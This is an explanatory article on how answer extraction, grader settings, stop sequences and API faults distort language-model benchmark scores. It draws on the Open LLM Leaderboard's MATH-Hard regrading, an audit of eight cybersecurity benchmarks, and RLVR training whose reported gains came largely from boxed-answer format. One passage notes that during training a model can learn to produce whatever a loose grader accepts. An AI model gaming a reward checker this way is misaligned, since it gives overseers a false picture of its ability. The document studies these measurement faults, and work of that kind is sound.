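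Users began to question the scores within weeks. In July, invalid-access (2024) pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's strongest models, had scored only 2.72%. Meta helped the maintainers find an error in how the grader parsed answers, and the maintainers re-scored the stored replies with corrected extraction. The model's score was 31% when MaziyarPanahi later asked about it in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*.

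In another thread, *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, huu-ontocord suspected that a formatting problem had caused Microsoft's Phi-3-small to score 0 on the benchmark. A maintainer re-ran the evaluation, got the same score, remarked that the test was hard for many models and closed the thread. But re-running the same grader can only reveal random errors, because if it cannot find a model's answers, it will fail to find them every time.

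The low scores also misled Hugging Face about what the models could do. When it announced the new tests, Hugging Face noted that chat models sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than the base models they were built from, and took this as a sign that some kinds of chat training impair mathematical ability. A simpler explanation is that a base model continues the pattern in the prompt, including the required sentence, while a chat model has learned its own way to present an answer.

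### Should the format count?

In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed asked in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct* why Alibaba's model scored much lower on MATH than its base version. A maintainer replied that the model hadn't used the required sentence, and that the leaderboard didn't count answers without it even if they were mathematically correct. The rule followed the Minerva version of the test, and the examples in the prompt showed the format.

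This rule has some justification, because picking up a format from a few examples is a skill that matters in practice. A program that reads a model's output may fail if the answer is in the wrong place. According to a user's summary in another thread, ChuckMcSneed's *Reason for high performance may be an error in evaluation*, a maintainer took the low score as a sign that chat training had weakened this skill in Qwen.

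A single MATH score mixes mathematical ability with the ability to follow the expected answer format. A model could score 0 because it solved nothing, or because it solved everything but put each answer in a box. Most people who look up the score want to know about mathematics. This also affects comparisons between models, as the other thread shows. A model derived from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ranked above the original on the leaderboard, and one participant estimated that with equal MATH scores the original would have been ahead by about half a point on average. The derived model may have gained its lead by returning to the expected format.

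The leaderboard also tested formatting separately with IFEval, which checks whether models follow explicit instructions such as "use format y", regardless of the quality of the content. A model that was bad at following formats could therefore lose points on both IFEval and MATH-Hard, and both scores counted toward its average.

The better solution is to measure mathematical ability and format-following separately. For its school arithmetic leaderboard, Scale Labs has people pick out each model's final answer so that the format doesn't affect the score. All the accuracies were higher than in its earlier, fully automated study. It takes less work to apply a strict and a flexible extraction rule to the same replies and publish both results. The flexible score is the better estimate of mathematical ability, and the difference between the two shows how often the model ignored the format.

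Hugging Face had come to share this view by 2025, when it replaced the grader and described the old rule as a problem for anyone who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics specifically.

### Three places to lose a correct answer

Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gave new MATH-Hard scores for all 3,751 models that people had submitted since June 2024. Math-Verify is a grader that Hugging Face had written for mathematical answers. The old grader had failed at each of its three stages:

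| Stage | Answer | Old grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars" | found nothing | 5 |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | found nothing | the union of two intervals |
| Comparison | 0.333333, compared with 1/3 | different | equal |

The \boxed command in the first example comes from LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and draws a frame around the answer. Many models learn to present final answers this way, but the old grader searched for the required sentence and missed these answers.

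In the second example, the grader found the answer but couldn't convert an interval into a SymPy expression. It had the same trouble with matrices and percentages. Sometimes it converted only part of an answer, as when it reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0. If the gold answers were converted the same way, a wrong equation would also have passed as long as it ended in "= 0".

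Whether the third example should count as correct is partly a matter of convention, since 0.333333 isn't exactly a third. But the old comparison also treated "k = 1" and "1" as different, and it failed to match {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}, which is the same set.

With Math-Verify, models got credit for 61 more problems on average, and the average score rose by 4.66 points. But scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers. Scores rose most in algebra and prealgebra, by nearly 90 points for some models. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking. In the overall ranking, which averages six tests, the first four places stayed the same, but many models climbed 200 places or more.

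The announcement presented these results as a correction. A rise in scores doesn't prove that on its own, because a grader that accepted everything would raise them even more. What makes it convincing here is that the largest gains went to models with a known reason for having lost points, and that for Qwen the old scores were far below the developer's own results. (Those results need some care. diegottt, in *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, set a MATH score of 80 from Qwen's developers against a 0 on the leaderboard, but the leaderboard used only the hardest problems.)

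Outsiders had trouble reproducing the new scores. The forum thread *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores* describes an attempt to reproduce the score for AceMath-1.5B-Instruct with the latest harness at the time. The results by subject average about 30% over all 1,324 problems, which did not match the leaderboard's score. Nobody in the thread established the cause, but two people can run the same test on the same model with different graders.

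### How Math-Verify compares formulas

The documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes the same three stages. To extract an answer, the program tries regular expressions in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, it tries the last match first, since models usually put their answers at the end. It keeps the first match it succeeds in converting into a SymPy expression.

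Before converting, it repairs common mistakes and removes text that doesn't affect the value. It reads "frac13" as 1/3, shortens "x = 1" to 1 and "10 cm" to 10, and turns 10% into 0.1. A parser then identifies the formula's structure, such as which terms belong to the numerator of a fraction.

To compare two expressions, the program starts with cheap tests and moves on to harder ones. It checks whether the strings are equal, then whether the expressions are the same apart from the order of their terms, like a + b and b + a. It compares numbers to a set precision. For other formulas it subtracts one from the other and simplifies. Suppose the gold answer is (p − q)/2 and the model writes ½(p − q). The strings differ, but

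(p − q)/2 − ½(p − q) = 0,

so the answers are equal. Sets, intervals and matrices have their own rules, such as comparing matrices entry by entry.

Subtracting one answer from the other can identify equivalent answers that canonicalization misses. No list of text replacements will turn x² − 2x + 1 into (x − 1)², but subtraction compares the two expressions directly, so neither has to be in a standard form.

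*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how much each stage can affect a more recent model's score. It used three methods to score the same 4,000 replies from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. The prompt told the model to end with a line starting "Answer:", but the model often boxed its answer instead.

| Grader | Score |
|---|---|
| Reads only the "Answer:" line, compares strings | 18.55% |
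| Also reads boxed answers, compares strings | 78.15% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% |

Finding the boxed answers added 59.6 points. The study attributes the other 18.2 points to algebraic comparison, though some of them may come from extraction, because Math-Verify also extracts answers differently. Results on the AIME competition support the study's explanation. AIME answers are whole numbers, which need little algebraic comparison, and Math-Verify added only 1.3 to 2.5 points there for the same model.

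### What Math-Verify still rejects

Math-Verify requires delimiters such as dollar signs around LaTeX formulas, and without them its LaTeX extractor finds nothing. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* reports that the default settings also miss an answer line that contains a word (such as "Answer: Evelyn"), a letter, or a fraction in bare LaTeX. Putting the contents of this line in a box and grading them again raised the scores of the original Qwen3 models, which box nearly all their answers, by at most 0.73 points. A model that follows the instruction and writes only the answer line would lose more points under the default settings.

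*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that Math-Verify could still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers, and warned that parsing can alter the gold answer. The Skywork team therefore first checked whether the parsed reply was identical to the original gold text, and ran Math-Verify's full comparison only if it wasn't.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured false negatives without anyone marking answers by hand. If a grader rejects a gold answer that has been rewritten in a way that can't change its meaning, such as by adding a line break, the grader must be wrong. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting, including some that do change the meaning, to 4,990 gold answers and tested four graders.

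Xin found that Math-Verify accepted 79.9% of the equivalent versions when set to extract LaTeX and 53.8% when set to extract plain expressions. These figures cover only the kinds of answer that each setting is supposed to handle. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the equivalent pairs, so "graded with Math-Verify" doesn't fully describe a method unless the setting is also given.

White space and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the LaTeX setting. Both settings accepted "\frac{1}{2}" but rejected the same answer with a full stop at the end, although the documentation lists spaces and dots among the things the program cleans up.

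Xin acknowledges that the percentages don't measure how many points a model would lose, because models don't produce all of these variants equally often. In studies of real replies, the error rates were smaller but still substantial. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), two other rule-based graders accepted between 78% and 95% of the correct answers, depending on the grader and the dataset. The language model GPT-4o, which makes mistakes of its own, judged which answers were correct.

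### The wrong answers that looser matching accepts

Rule-based graders for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that these graders have a precision of at least 0.99, so at least 99 of every 100 answers they accept are correct. Their average recall, the share of correct answers they accept, is 0.86 to 0.93. The high precision is further reason to think that models deserved most of the points they gained on MATH-Hard in 2025.

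Every kind of flexibility carries some risk, though. One grader in Xin's audit, which was not Math-Verify, accepts a number if

|answer − gold| ≤ 0.0001 × |gold|.

For a gold answer of 500, the grader allows a difference of up to 0.05, which is harmless. At 10,000 it allows a difference of 1, so 10,001 passes. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the gold answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the gold answer was 10,000 or more. Over all the sizes Xin tested, it accepted 16%, an average that doesn't show this sharp boundary. Both Math-Verify settings rejected all the off-by-one answers.

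Algebraic comparison has a different weakness because some questions ask for a particular form. If the task is to factor x² − 2x + 1, the answer is (x − 1)², but a purely algebraic test would also accept the answer of a model that just repeated the original expression, since the difference between the two is zero. "Simplify √8" has the same problem.

Math-Verify treats an interval and the equivalent inequality differently depending on which one is the gold answer. If the gold answer is the interval (1, 2) and the model writes 1 < x < 2, the program rejects the reply, because the task may have been to solve an inequality and the model may only have copied it. As a result, a model that solves the problem properly but writes the solution as an inequality loses the point. If the gold answer is the inequality and the model writes the interval, the program accepts it. A user who mixes up the order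 of the two answers will therefore get different scores.

Loose extraction can also give credit for text that the model didn't present as its answer. Math-Verify's documentation advises against combining its search for answer letters with its other extractors, because the search tends to pick up a stray A, B, C or D elsewhere in the text. The MATH-500 grader that the company Liquid AI uses for its own models looks for a boxed answer, then for an answer line, and otherwise takes the last number in the reply. Taking the last number catches answers in unexpected formats, but if a reply ends with "I checked this 2 times", the grader extracts 2 as the answer.

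Hugging Face recommends stricter settings when developers use Math-Verify to train a model, so that the model has to write valid LaTeX to earn its reward. In training, unlike in testing, a model can learn to produce whatever a loose grader accepts. Model judges tend to be even looser than rule-based graders. In one comparison on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

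### The end of the leaderboard

The corrected ranking lasted about a month. In March 2025 a Hugging Face user, burtenshaw, described the leaderboard as "completed, retired" and recommended several leaderboards that other groups maintained. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the Open LLM Leaderboard as an archived project that had evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023.

InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) describes the leaderboard's replacement, launched in February 2026, in which each benchmark hosts its own leaderboard and collects scores from the pages of individual models. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluate on the Hub*, anyone can submit a result for any model, and a badge shows whether it is verified or comes from the community. Hugging Face could correct thousands of scores at once on the old leaderboard because it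 had tested every model itself and kept the replies. If a benchmark on the new system has a faulty grader, the people who submitted the scores may have to regrade the models' replies, if they still have them.

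## Eight cybersecurity benchmarks re-run under one set of rules

The errors on the Open LLM Leaderboard were found one at a time, usually because a user noticed an odd score. In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute published *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, a systematic search for such errors. They examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, including 30,000 from RedSage-Bench. Some tasks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In others, the model must classify a software vulnerability, rate its severity or name the group behind an attack.

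They tested ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models, and four trained specifically for cybersecurity. They scored each model under each benchmark's own rules and again under a standard set. The standard rules kept the questions and gold answers but used consistent prompts, generation settings and scoring wherever the task allowed.

The benchmarks' own rules were often hard to establish. The team looked up nine settings for each benchmark, 72 in all, including the stop sequence and the extraction rule. The documentation left 36 undefined, and for eight more, it conflicted with the released code or the code was inconsistent. Where nothing settled the correct setting, the team had to choose one, so some of the "original" scores depend on its choices.

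SECURE came without a rule for extracting answers from replies, so the team reconstructed one that took the first answer letter in the reply. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, often began by repeating the list of options, and the rule picked up the "A" from that list. The model scored 11.4% on one SECURE task under this rule, compared with 78.5% under the standard rules. A different reconstruction might have produced a score much higher than 11.4%.

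### The same replies or new ones

Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which grades stored replies again, from re-generation, which collects new replies after changing a prompt or setting. Only re-scoring isolates the grader's effect, because new replies can differ in content as well as format, and a company can change a commercial model under the same name.

A test on CyberMetric, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions, shows how re-generating answers can mix several effects in one score change. The benchmark's paper specifies random sampling, but the released script doesn't turn it on, so the model always wrote its most probable next token. With the same grader, switching to the documented setting raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%. The totals imply that 237 answers went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. Much of the gain came from format, because under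 the script's setting the model often continued the instructions instead of answering.

Some faults require generating new responses because the stored text doesn't contain an answer, as with the missing decimals in DROP. For a few faults, the team had no controlled comparison, so it estimated the damage from the gap between the affected model and its peers. CyberMetric's prompt ends with the template "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the template repeatedly, and Foundation-Sec wrote nothing for 490 of the 500 questions. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, which was 90.9 points below the median of the unaffected models. That gap overstates the damage if Foundation-Sec is also a weaker model, which seems likely because it scored 85.2% under the standard rules.

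### Two readable answers out of 1,000

One task in CTI-Bench describes a vulnerability and asks for its CWE number, which identifies a type of weakness in a public catalog. Gemma-4 often wrote meaningless strings such as "262594. 262594.", and the grader found a CWE number in only two of its 1,000 replies. Both were correct. The benchmark's code left replies with no readable answer out of the denominator, so Gemma-4 scored 100% instead of the 0.2% it would have scored over all 1,000 questions.

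If c answers are correct, v are readable and n is the number of questions, then

c/n = (c/v) × (v/n).

The score over all questions is therefore the accuracy on readable answers multiplied by the share of answers that are readable. It depends on both knowledge and formatting, as the MATH-Hard scores did.

The 100% is absurd, but 0.2% is also a poor measure of what Gemma-4 knows, since it scored 70.9% under the standard rules. The audit lists 19 cases in which the two denominators give accuracies more than five points apart. In all 19, the score over readable answers is closer to the score under the standard rules. Five of them, in percent:

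| Model and task | Readable answers only | All questions | Standard rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench weakness types | 100.0 | 0.2 | 70.9 |
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE weakness types | 100.0 | 9.4 | 94.1 |
| Foundation-Sec, SECURE true-or-false | 77.8 | 1.5 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.3, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 66.1 | 24.7 | 65.6 |
| Primus-Merged, CTI-Bench multiple choice | 17.6 | 0.2 | 45.0 |

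Leaving out unreadable answers can work if readability is unrelated to whether the model knows the answer, because the readable answers are then a fair sample. But two answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, and a model could raise its score by not answering hard questions. Readers need to know how many answers such a score covers to judge it.

Whether a benchmark excludes replies without a usable answer or counts them as wrong hardly matters when there are very few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also excludes them, but it got a valid score for 101,977 of 102,048 replies. Counting the other 71 as wrong would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

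For tasks that award partial credit, the evaluator also has to decide how much a missing answer should cost. AthenaBench asks models to rate the severity of vulnerabilities on a standard scale that goes up to 10. Its score is

100 × max(0, 1 − average error / 7.7),

and its code leaves out unreadable ratings. Berriche and colleagues put them back in and gave each the maximum error of 10. Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4 to 0, and the median fall among the nine affected models was 55.9 points. This penalty is severe. A model that rated half of the vulnerabilities perfectly and gave no readable rating for the rest would have an average error of 5 and a score of only 35.

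### Exact match and prefix match

RedSage-Bench's code computes three scores for written answers and doesn't mark any of them as official. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the gold letter, prefix match only requires the reply to begin with it, and the third method searches for a letter with a regex. The table shows these scores in percent, along with a log-probability score for the models that provide probabilities.

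| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regex | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | – |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2 | 86.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
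| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 | 26.7 |

Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match because it often wrote the correct letter and then continued in prose. The first three columns use the same stored replies, so the differences between them come entirely from the grader. The choice of grader also affects the ranking. RedSage-Qwen3, from the benchmark's developers, is seventh under exact match and joint fourth under prefix match.

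When scoring changed from exact to prefix match, six models gained 1.8 points or less and the other four gained between 24.5 and 79.7. The median gain of 1.3 points therefore doesn't describe a typical model.

Prefix match would reject "The answer is B", and it could accept a reply that merely begins with the article "A". None of the three methods worked for GPT-OSS, which scored at most 25.5%, about what guessing would give. It averaged 84.7% when it generated new replies under the standard rules.

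Primus-Merged often kept writing after its answer, which also caused scoring problems in CTI-Bench. The prompt for a severity task asks for a rating code on the last line, but the released rule takes the last code anywhere in the reply. In one reply, the model gave the correct code and then described a "course unit". The released rule accepts this answer, while a rule that reads only the last line finds no code. Among replies in which at least one rule found a code, the two rules gave different results on 30.4% across all ten models and on 96.5% for Primus-Merged.

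APT28 and Fancy Bear are two names for one hacking group, so a fair grader should accept either. But CTI-Bench's more lenient score also credits groups that are only related to the right one, such as Transparent Tribe when the gold answer is SideCopy. This raised Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70%. The benchmark's developers have to decide whether the task should give credit for a related group.

The exact-match failure affects people who use RedSage-Bench's released code to grade written answers, but it did not produce the benchmark's published scores. *RedSage* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes scoring the multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, partly to avoid parsing errors, and reports 74.8% for Primus-Merged.

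### Empty replies and error messages

The code for written answers in RedSage-Bench also uses a line break as its stop sequence. This works for a model that writes one letter and then starts a new line, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so its output was cut off before it had given an answer. Every reply was empty, and the model scored 0%.

Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, gave the model enough tokens to finish its reasoning, and deleted the reasoning before looking for the answer. The model then scored 85.9%. The stop sequence explains the earlier score of zero, but removing it alone might not have been enough, because the original limit of 100 tokens could also have cut off the reasoning. This problem would not have appeared with the earlier Qwen3 models in the RedSage-Bench paper, which were tested with reasoning turned off.

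GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because it never received the questions. The benchmark allowed five tokens per answer, but the Azure service that hosted the model required a limit of at least 16. Azure rejected all 2,189 requests, and the evaluation code saved the error messages as replies. The extraction rule then searched those messages for the letters A to D and happened to find the correct letter for six or seven questions. Raising the limit to 16 tokens brought the score to 81.4%.

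Someone might have checked the replies if the score had been exactly zero, but 0.3% looks like the score of a model that answered and did badly.

### Letter probabilities and written letters

The log-probability column in the table above shows that scoring by letter probabilities, instead of scoring written answers with a regex, raised Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 26.7. The stop sequence did not cause these differences, because the written answers came from runs without it.

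Both models averaged about 87% under the standard rules, close to the higher of each model's two scores. This suggests that the lower scores were faulty. Gemma-4's lower score came from written answers, and Qwen3.6's came from letter probabilities.

Which method gives the same model a higher score can depend on the benchmark. On MMLU-CS, the 100 computer security questions in MMLU, using letter probabilities raised Qwen3.6's score from 57% to 80%. The median difference between the methods on RedSage-Bench was 2.8 points, so they usually agree fairly well, but a low score from one is a reason to check the other.

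Other faults also had a small median effect and a very large maximum. Changing the sampling setting on CyberMetric moved the ten models' scores by a median of 1.9 points, but moved Primus-Merged's score by 40. A few faults, such as the missing severity ratings in AthenaBench, had a large effect on most models. The most extreme examples in the audit are a poor guide to how far off a typical published score is.

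### How much the rankings changed

Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark when the team switched to the standard rules. GPT-5.4 did not, but the published rank changes are consistent only with an original SecEval score of 81.4%, which is the repaired figure. The released code gave it 0.3%, and from that score it would have risen from last place to first on SecEval.

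The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, where all four cybersecurity models fell by three to seven places and Gemma-4 rose by six. Someone choosing a specialized model from the original ranking could easily have picked a worse one. However, MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, and the original ranking scored written answers, whereas MMLU's own code compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters.

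The random choice of questions probably doesn't explain the larger movements in rank. The team randomly resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every movement of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples. The resampling doesn't account for variation between repeated runs of the same model, which the team did not measure.

The movements also can't all be due to grading, because the standard rules changed the prompts and generation settings too. To separate these effects, Berriche and colleagues first graded the original and the new replies with the same regex. They then kept the new replies and replaced the regex with a model judge. The table shows the correlation between the rankings before and after each change, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

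| Benchmark | All changes | New replies, same regex | Same replies, judge instead of regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

New replies changed the order more than the new grader did on five of the eight benchmarks. On AthenaBench, replacing the grader left the order almost unchanged. (The last two columns leave out the tasks about naming attackers, which a regex can't grade reliably.)

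The model judge, GPT-5.4, is another possible source of error, and it was also one of the ten models compared. When Sonnet 4.6 graded the stored replies of the other nine models, it agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored its own replies only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 verdicts in a random sample and on 113 of 120 in a sample of difficult cases. The judge's errors therefore seem too rare to explain the large changes, though they could affect the order of models with similar scores.

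The audit covers only cybersecurity. The team chose this field partly because its benchmarks vary widely and many of its answers are easy to check, which makes faults easier to see. Faulty stop sequences and extraction rules also occur in other fields, but the audit can't show whether they are as common there.

### Faults at API providers

Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own benchmark tests, thinks the largest source of evaluation errors is bugs and instability at API providers, the services that host models and return their replies. It ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

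Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the advertised token limit. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how much a model should reason, so GPT-OSS performed the same at all three reasoning levels. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, which is inconvenient because people most want test results just after a release.

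Part of the gap between providers depends on how the evaluator counts failed requests. Epoch AI retried each one up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed. This is reasonable for comparing providers, since a user whose request fails gets no answer. But it is a poor way to measure the model itself, and for its public results Epoch AI normally makes sure no failed requests remain before reporting a score.

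Epoch AI separates these faults from legitimate choices that also change scores. For agents, the choice with the largest effect is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Switching scaffolds changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by up to 15 points. Prompts and sampling settings mattered less on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored between 74% and 80% there across several combinations of the two, and that range could be due to chance.

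Neither study shows whether providers or graders cause more errors overall. Epoch AI discussed scoring but did not compare graders on the same replies. Berriche and colleagues ran the eight open-weight models on their own hardware, so provider faults could affect only GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. They found one such fault, Azure's minimum token limit, which lowered GPT-5.4's score by 81 points. A string-matching grader scores an empty reply as zero whether a stop sequence, a token limit or an overloaded server caused it, so evaluators need to record failed requests separately from wrong answers.

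## Training gains that came from where the answer was written

The grading errors described so far changed the scores of finished models, but developers also use graders during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce replies that pass. If the program checks only one place in the reply for the answer, the model learns to write it there. Its score then rises on a benchmark whose grader checks the same place, even if its answers are no better than before.

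### How a model learns a format

Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making RLVR popular. Most open reasoning models now rely on it. The model writes several replies to the same problem, and the grader gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reply with the rest of its group:

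advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The algorithm makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a problem and four are correct. Two of the correct replies put the answer in a LaTeX box, and the other two state it in a sentence. If the grader accepts only boxed answers, it rewards only the two correct boxed replies. Each of those gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the other six gets −0.58. Training therefore discourages the two correct unboxed replies as much as the four wrong ones.

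*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a setup like this in verl, a software package for such training. The default prompt for Alibaba's Qwen models has them put the final answer in a box, and the grader uses the box's contents to assign the reward. This is fair for training because the prompt includes the rule. But if researchers then compare the trained model with the original using a grader that reads only boxes, they may underrate the original, which hasn't learned to box its answers consistently.

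### One question, two scores

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of the apparent progress from training can come from where a model writes its answer. In one example, from a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, the models had to find a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A SimpleRL-Zoo version, which other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics, ended with "Anna's average speed is" and a boxed B. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes gives the point only to the trained model.

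Lyu scored the same stored replies twice. An extractor copied from public evaluation or training code gives the reported gain, which is the trained model's accuracy minus the base model's. Lyu's own extractor gives the fixed-extractor gain. It accepts a letter in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", after "option" or "choice", or alone on a line. If it finds none of these, it marks the reply wrong. Then

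format gain = reported gain − fixed-extractor gain,

format share = format gain / reported gain.

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain was 30.6 points and the fixed-extractor gain was 9.8. The format gain was the remaining 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies, compared with seven of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the extractor from Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code found the correct letter, often because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. With that extractor, the gain almost disappeared:

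| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box or explicit statement | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box, set phrases, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The last row comes from OpenAI's evaluation code, whose own prompt asks for that line. Lyu's prompts didn't ask for it.

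### The result for four pairs of models

The main result covers four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained from it with RLVR alone. Three pairs start from Qwen models and one from Mistral-7B. Lyu tested them on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. These multiple-choice tests fall outside the mathematics that the training rewarded, so researchers often take gains on them as a sign that the learning transfers.

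Lyu treats each combination of a pair, a benchmark, a prompt and an extractor as one comparison. In 46 comparisons, the reported gain was clearly positive and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' replies. The reported gain averaged 22.5 points, and the fixed-extractor gain averaged 4.0. The format share, which is the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

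The cause is that the trained models used boxes more often than the base models. Among replies in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 66.9% of the trained models' replies contained a box, compared with 29.5% of the base models'. Asking for a box in the prompt reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models still used boxes less often.

Keeping only comparisons with a clear reported gain could inflate the result, because it favors extractors that happened to suit the trained model. Across all 100 comparisons in which the fixed extractor could read both models' answers, Lyu's totals work out to an average gain of 7.5 points as reported and 1.6 points with the fixed extractor, so format accounts for 79% of the reported gain. Selecting for clear gains therefore made the average reported gain much larger but hardly changed the share that came from format.

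Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. To check this, two Claude models read 2,720 of the replies and reported which option each one chose, and a third settled their disagreements. They did not see the gold answers or which model had written each reply. The format share was 77% based on their readings (interval 70% to 85%), compared with 82% using the fixed extractor. When the extractor found an answer, the Claude models agreed with it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers the extractor had missed, and these were correct more often for the trained models, which explains the lower share. The sample was too small to show whether the two shares really differ, and no person has checked the replies.

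### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

A larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe called DAPO, showed almost no format gain. The share was 2.1% over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a box, the 32B base model used one in 99.2% of its replies, compared with 42.2% for the base models in the four smaller pairs. Without that request, the trained model used a box in only 14.8%. The format gain was small because training had not moved this model's answers into boxes as much as it had in the smaller pairs.

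Before generating these replies, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7B and below. That limit is sensible, but one pair can't show that size is the reason, because the 32B pair also came from a different lab and a different training recipe.

The prompt can affect the format share as much as the model does. In an earlier trial with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, the format share was 31% with a different system message, compared with 86–88% with the main prompts. In that trial, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its replies, compared with 24% for the trained model. When they did answer, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the trained model, so most of the remaining gain came from answering more often. The format share excludes this gain. Answering more often helps users, but it is weak evidence of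 better reasoning.

A fixed extractor can also understate the trained model's accuracy. In a 100-question trial with a pair of Llama-3.1-8B models, the trained model scored 19 points lower because training had moved answers out of the places the extractor checks. On the replies the extractor could parse, the trained model was slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 73.8%.

Lyu cautions that none of this breaks down the gains that developers published. The SimpleRL-Zoo team used its own prompt, random sampling and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also reads letters outside boxes. Their MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B can still be compared with the ones from Lyu's replies, here with the prompt that asked for a box:

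| Source of the scores | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.0% | 56.6% | 18.6 |
| Lyu's replies, boxes only | 24.0% | 55.8% | 31.8 |
| Lyu's replies, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | 3.8 |

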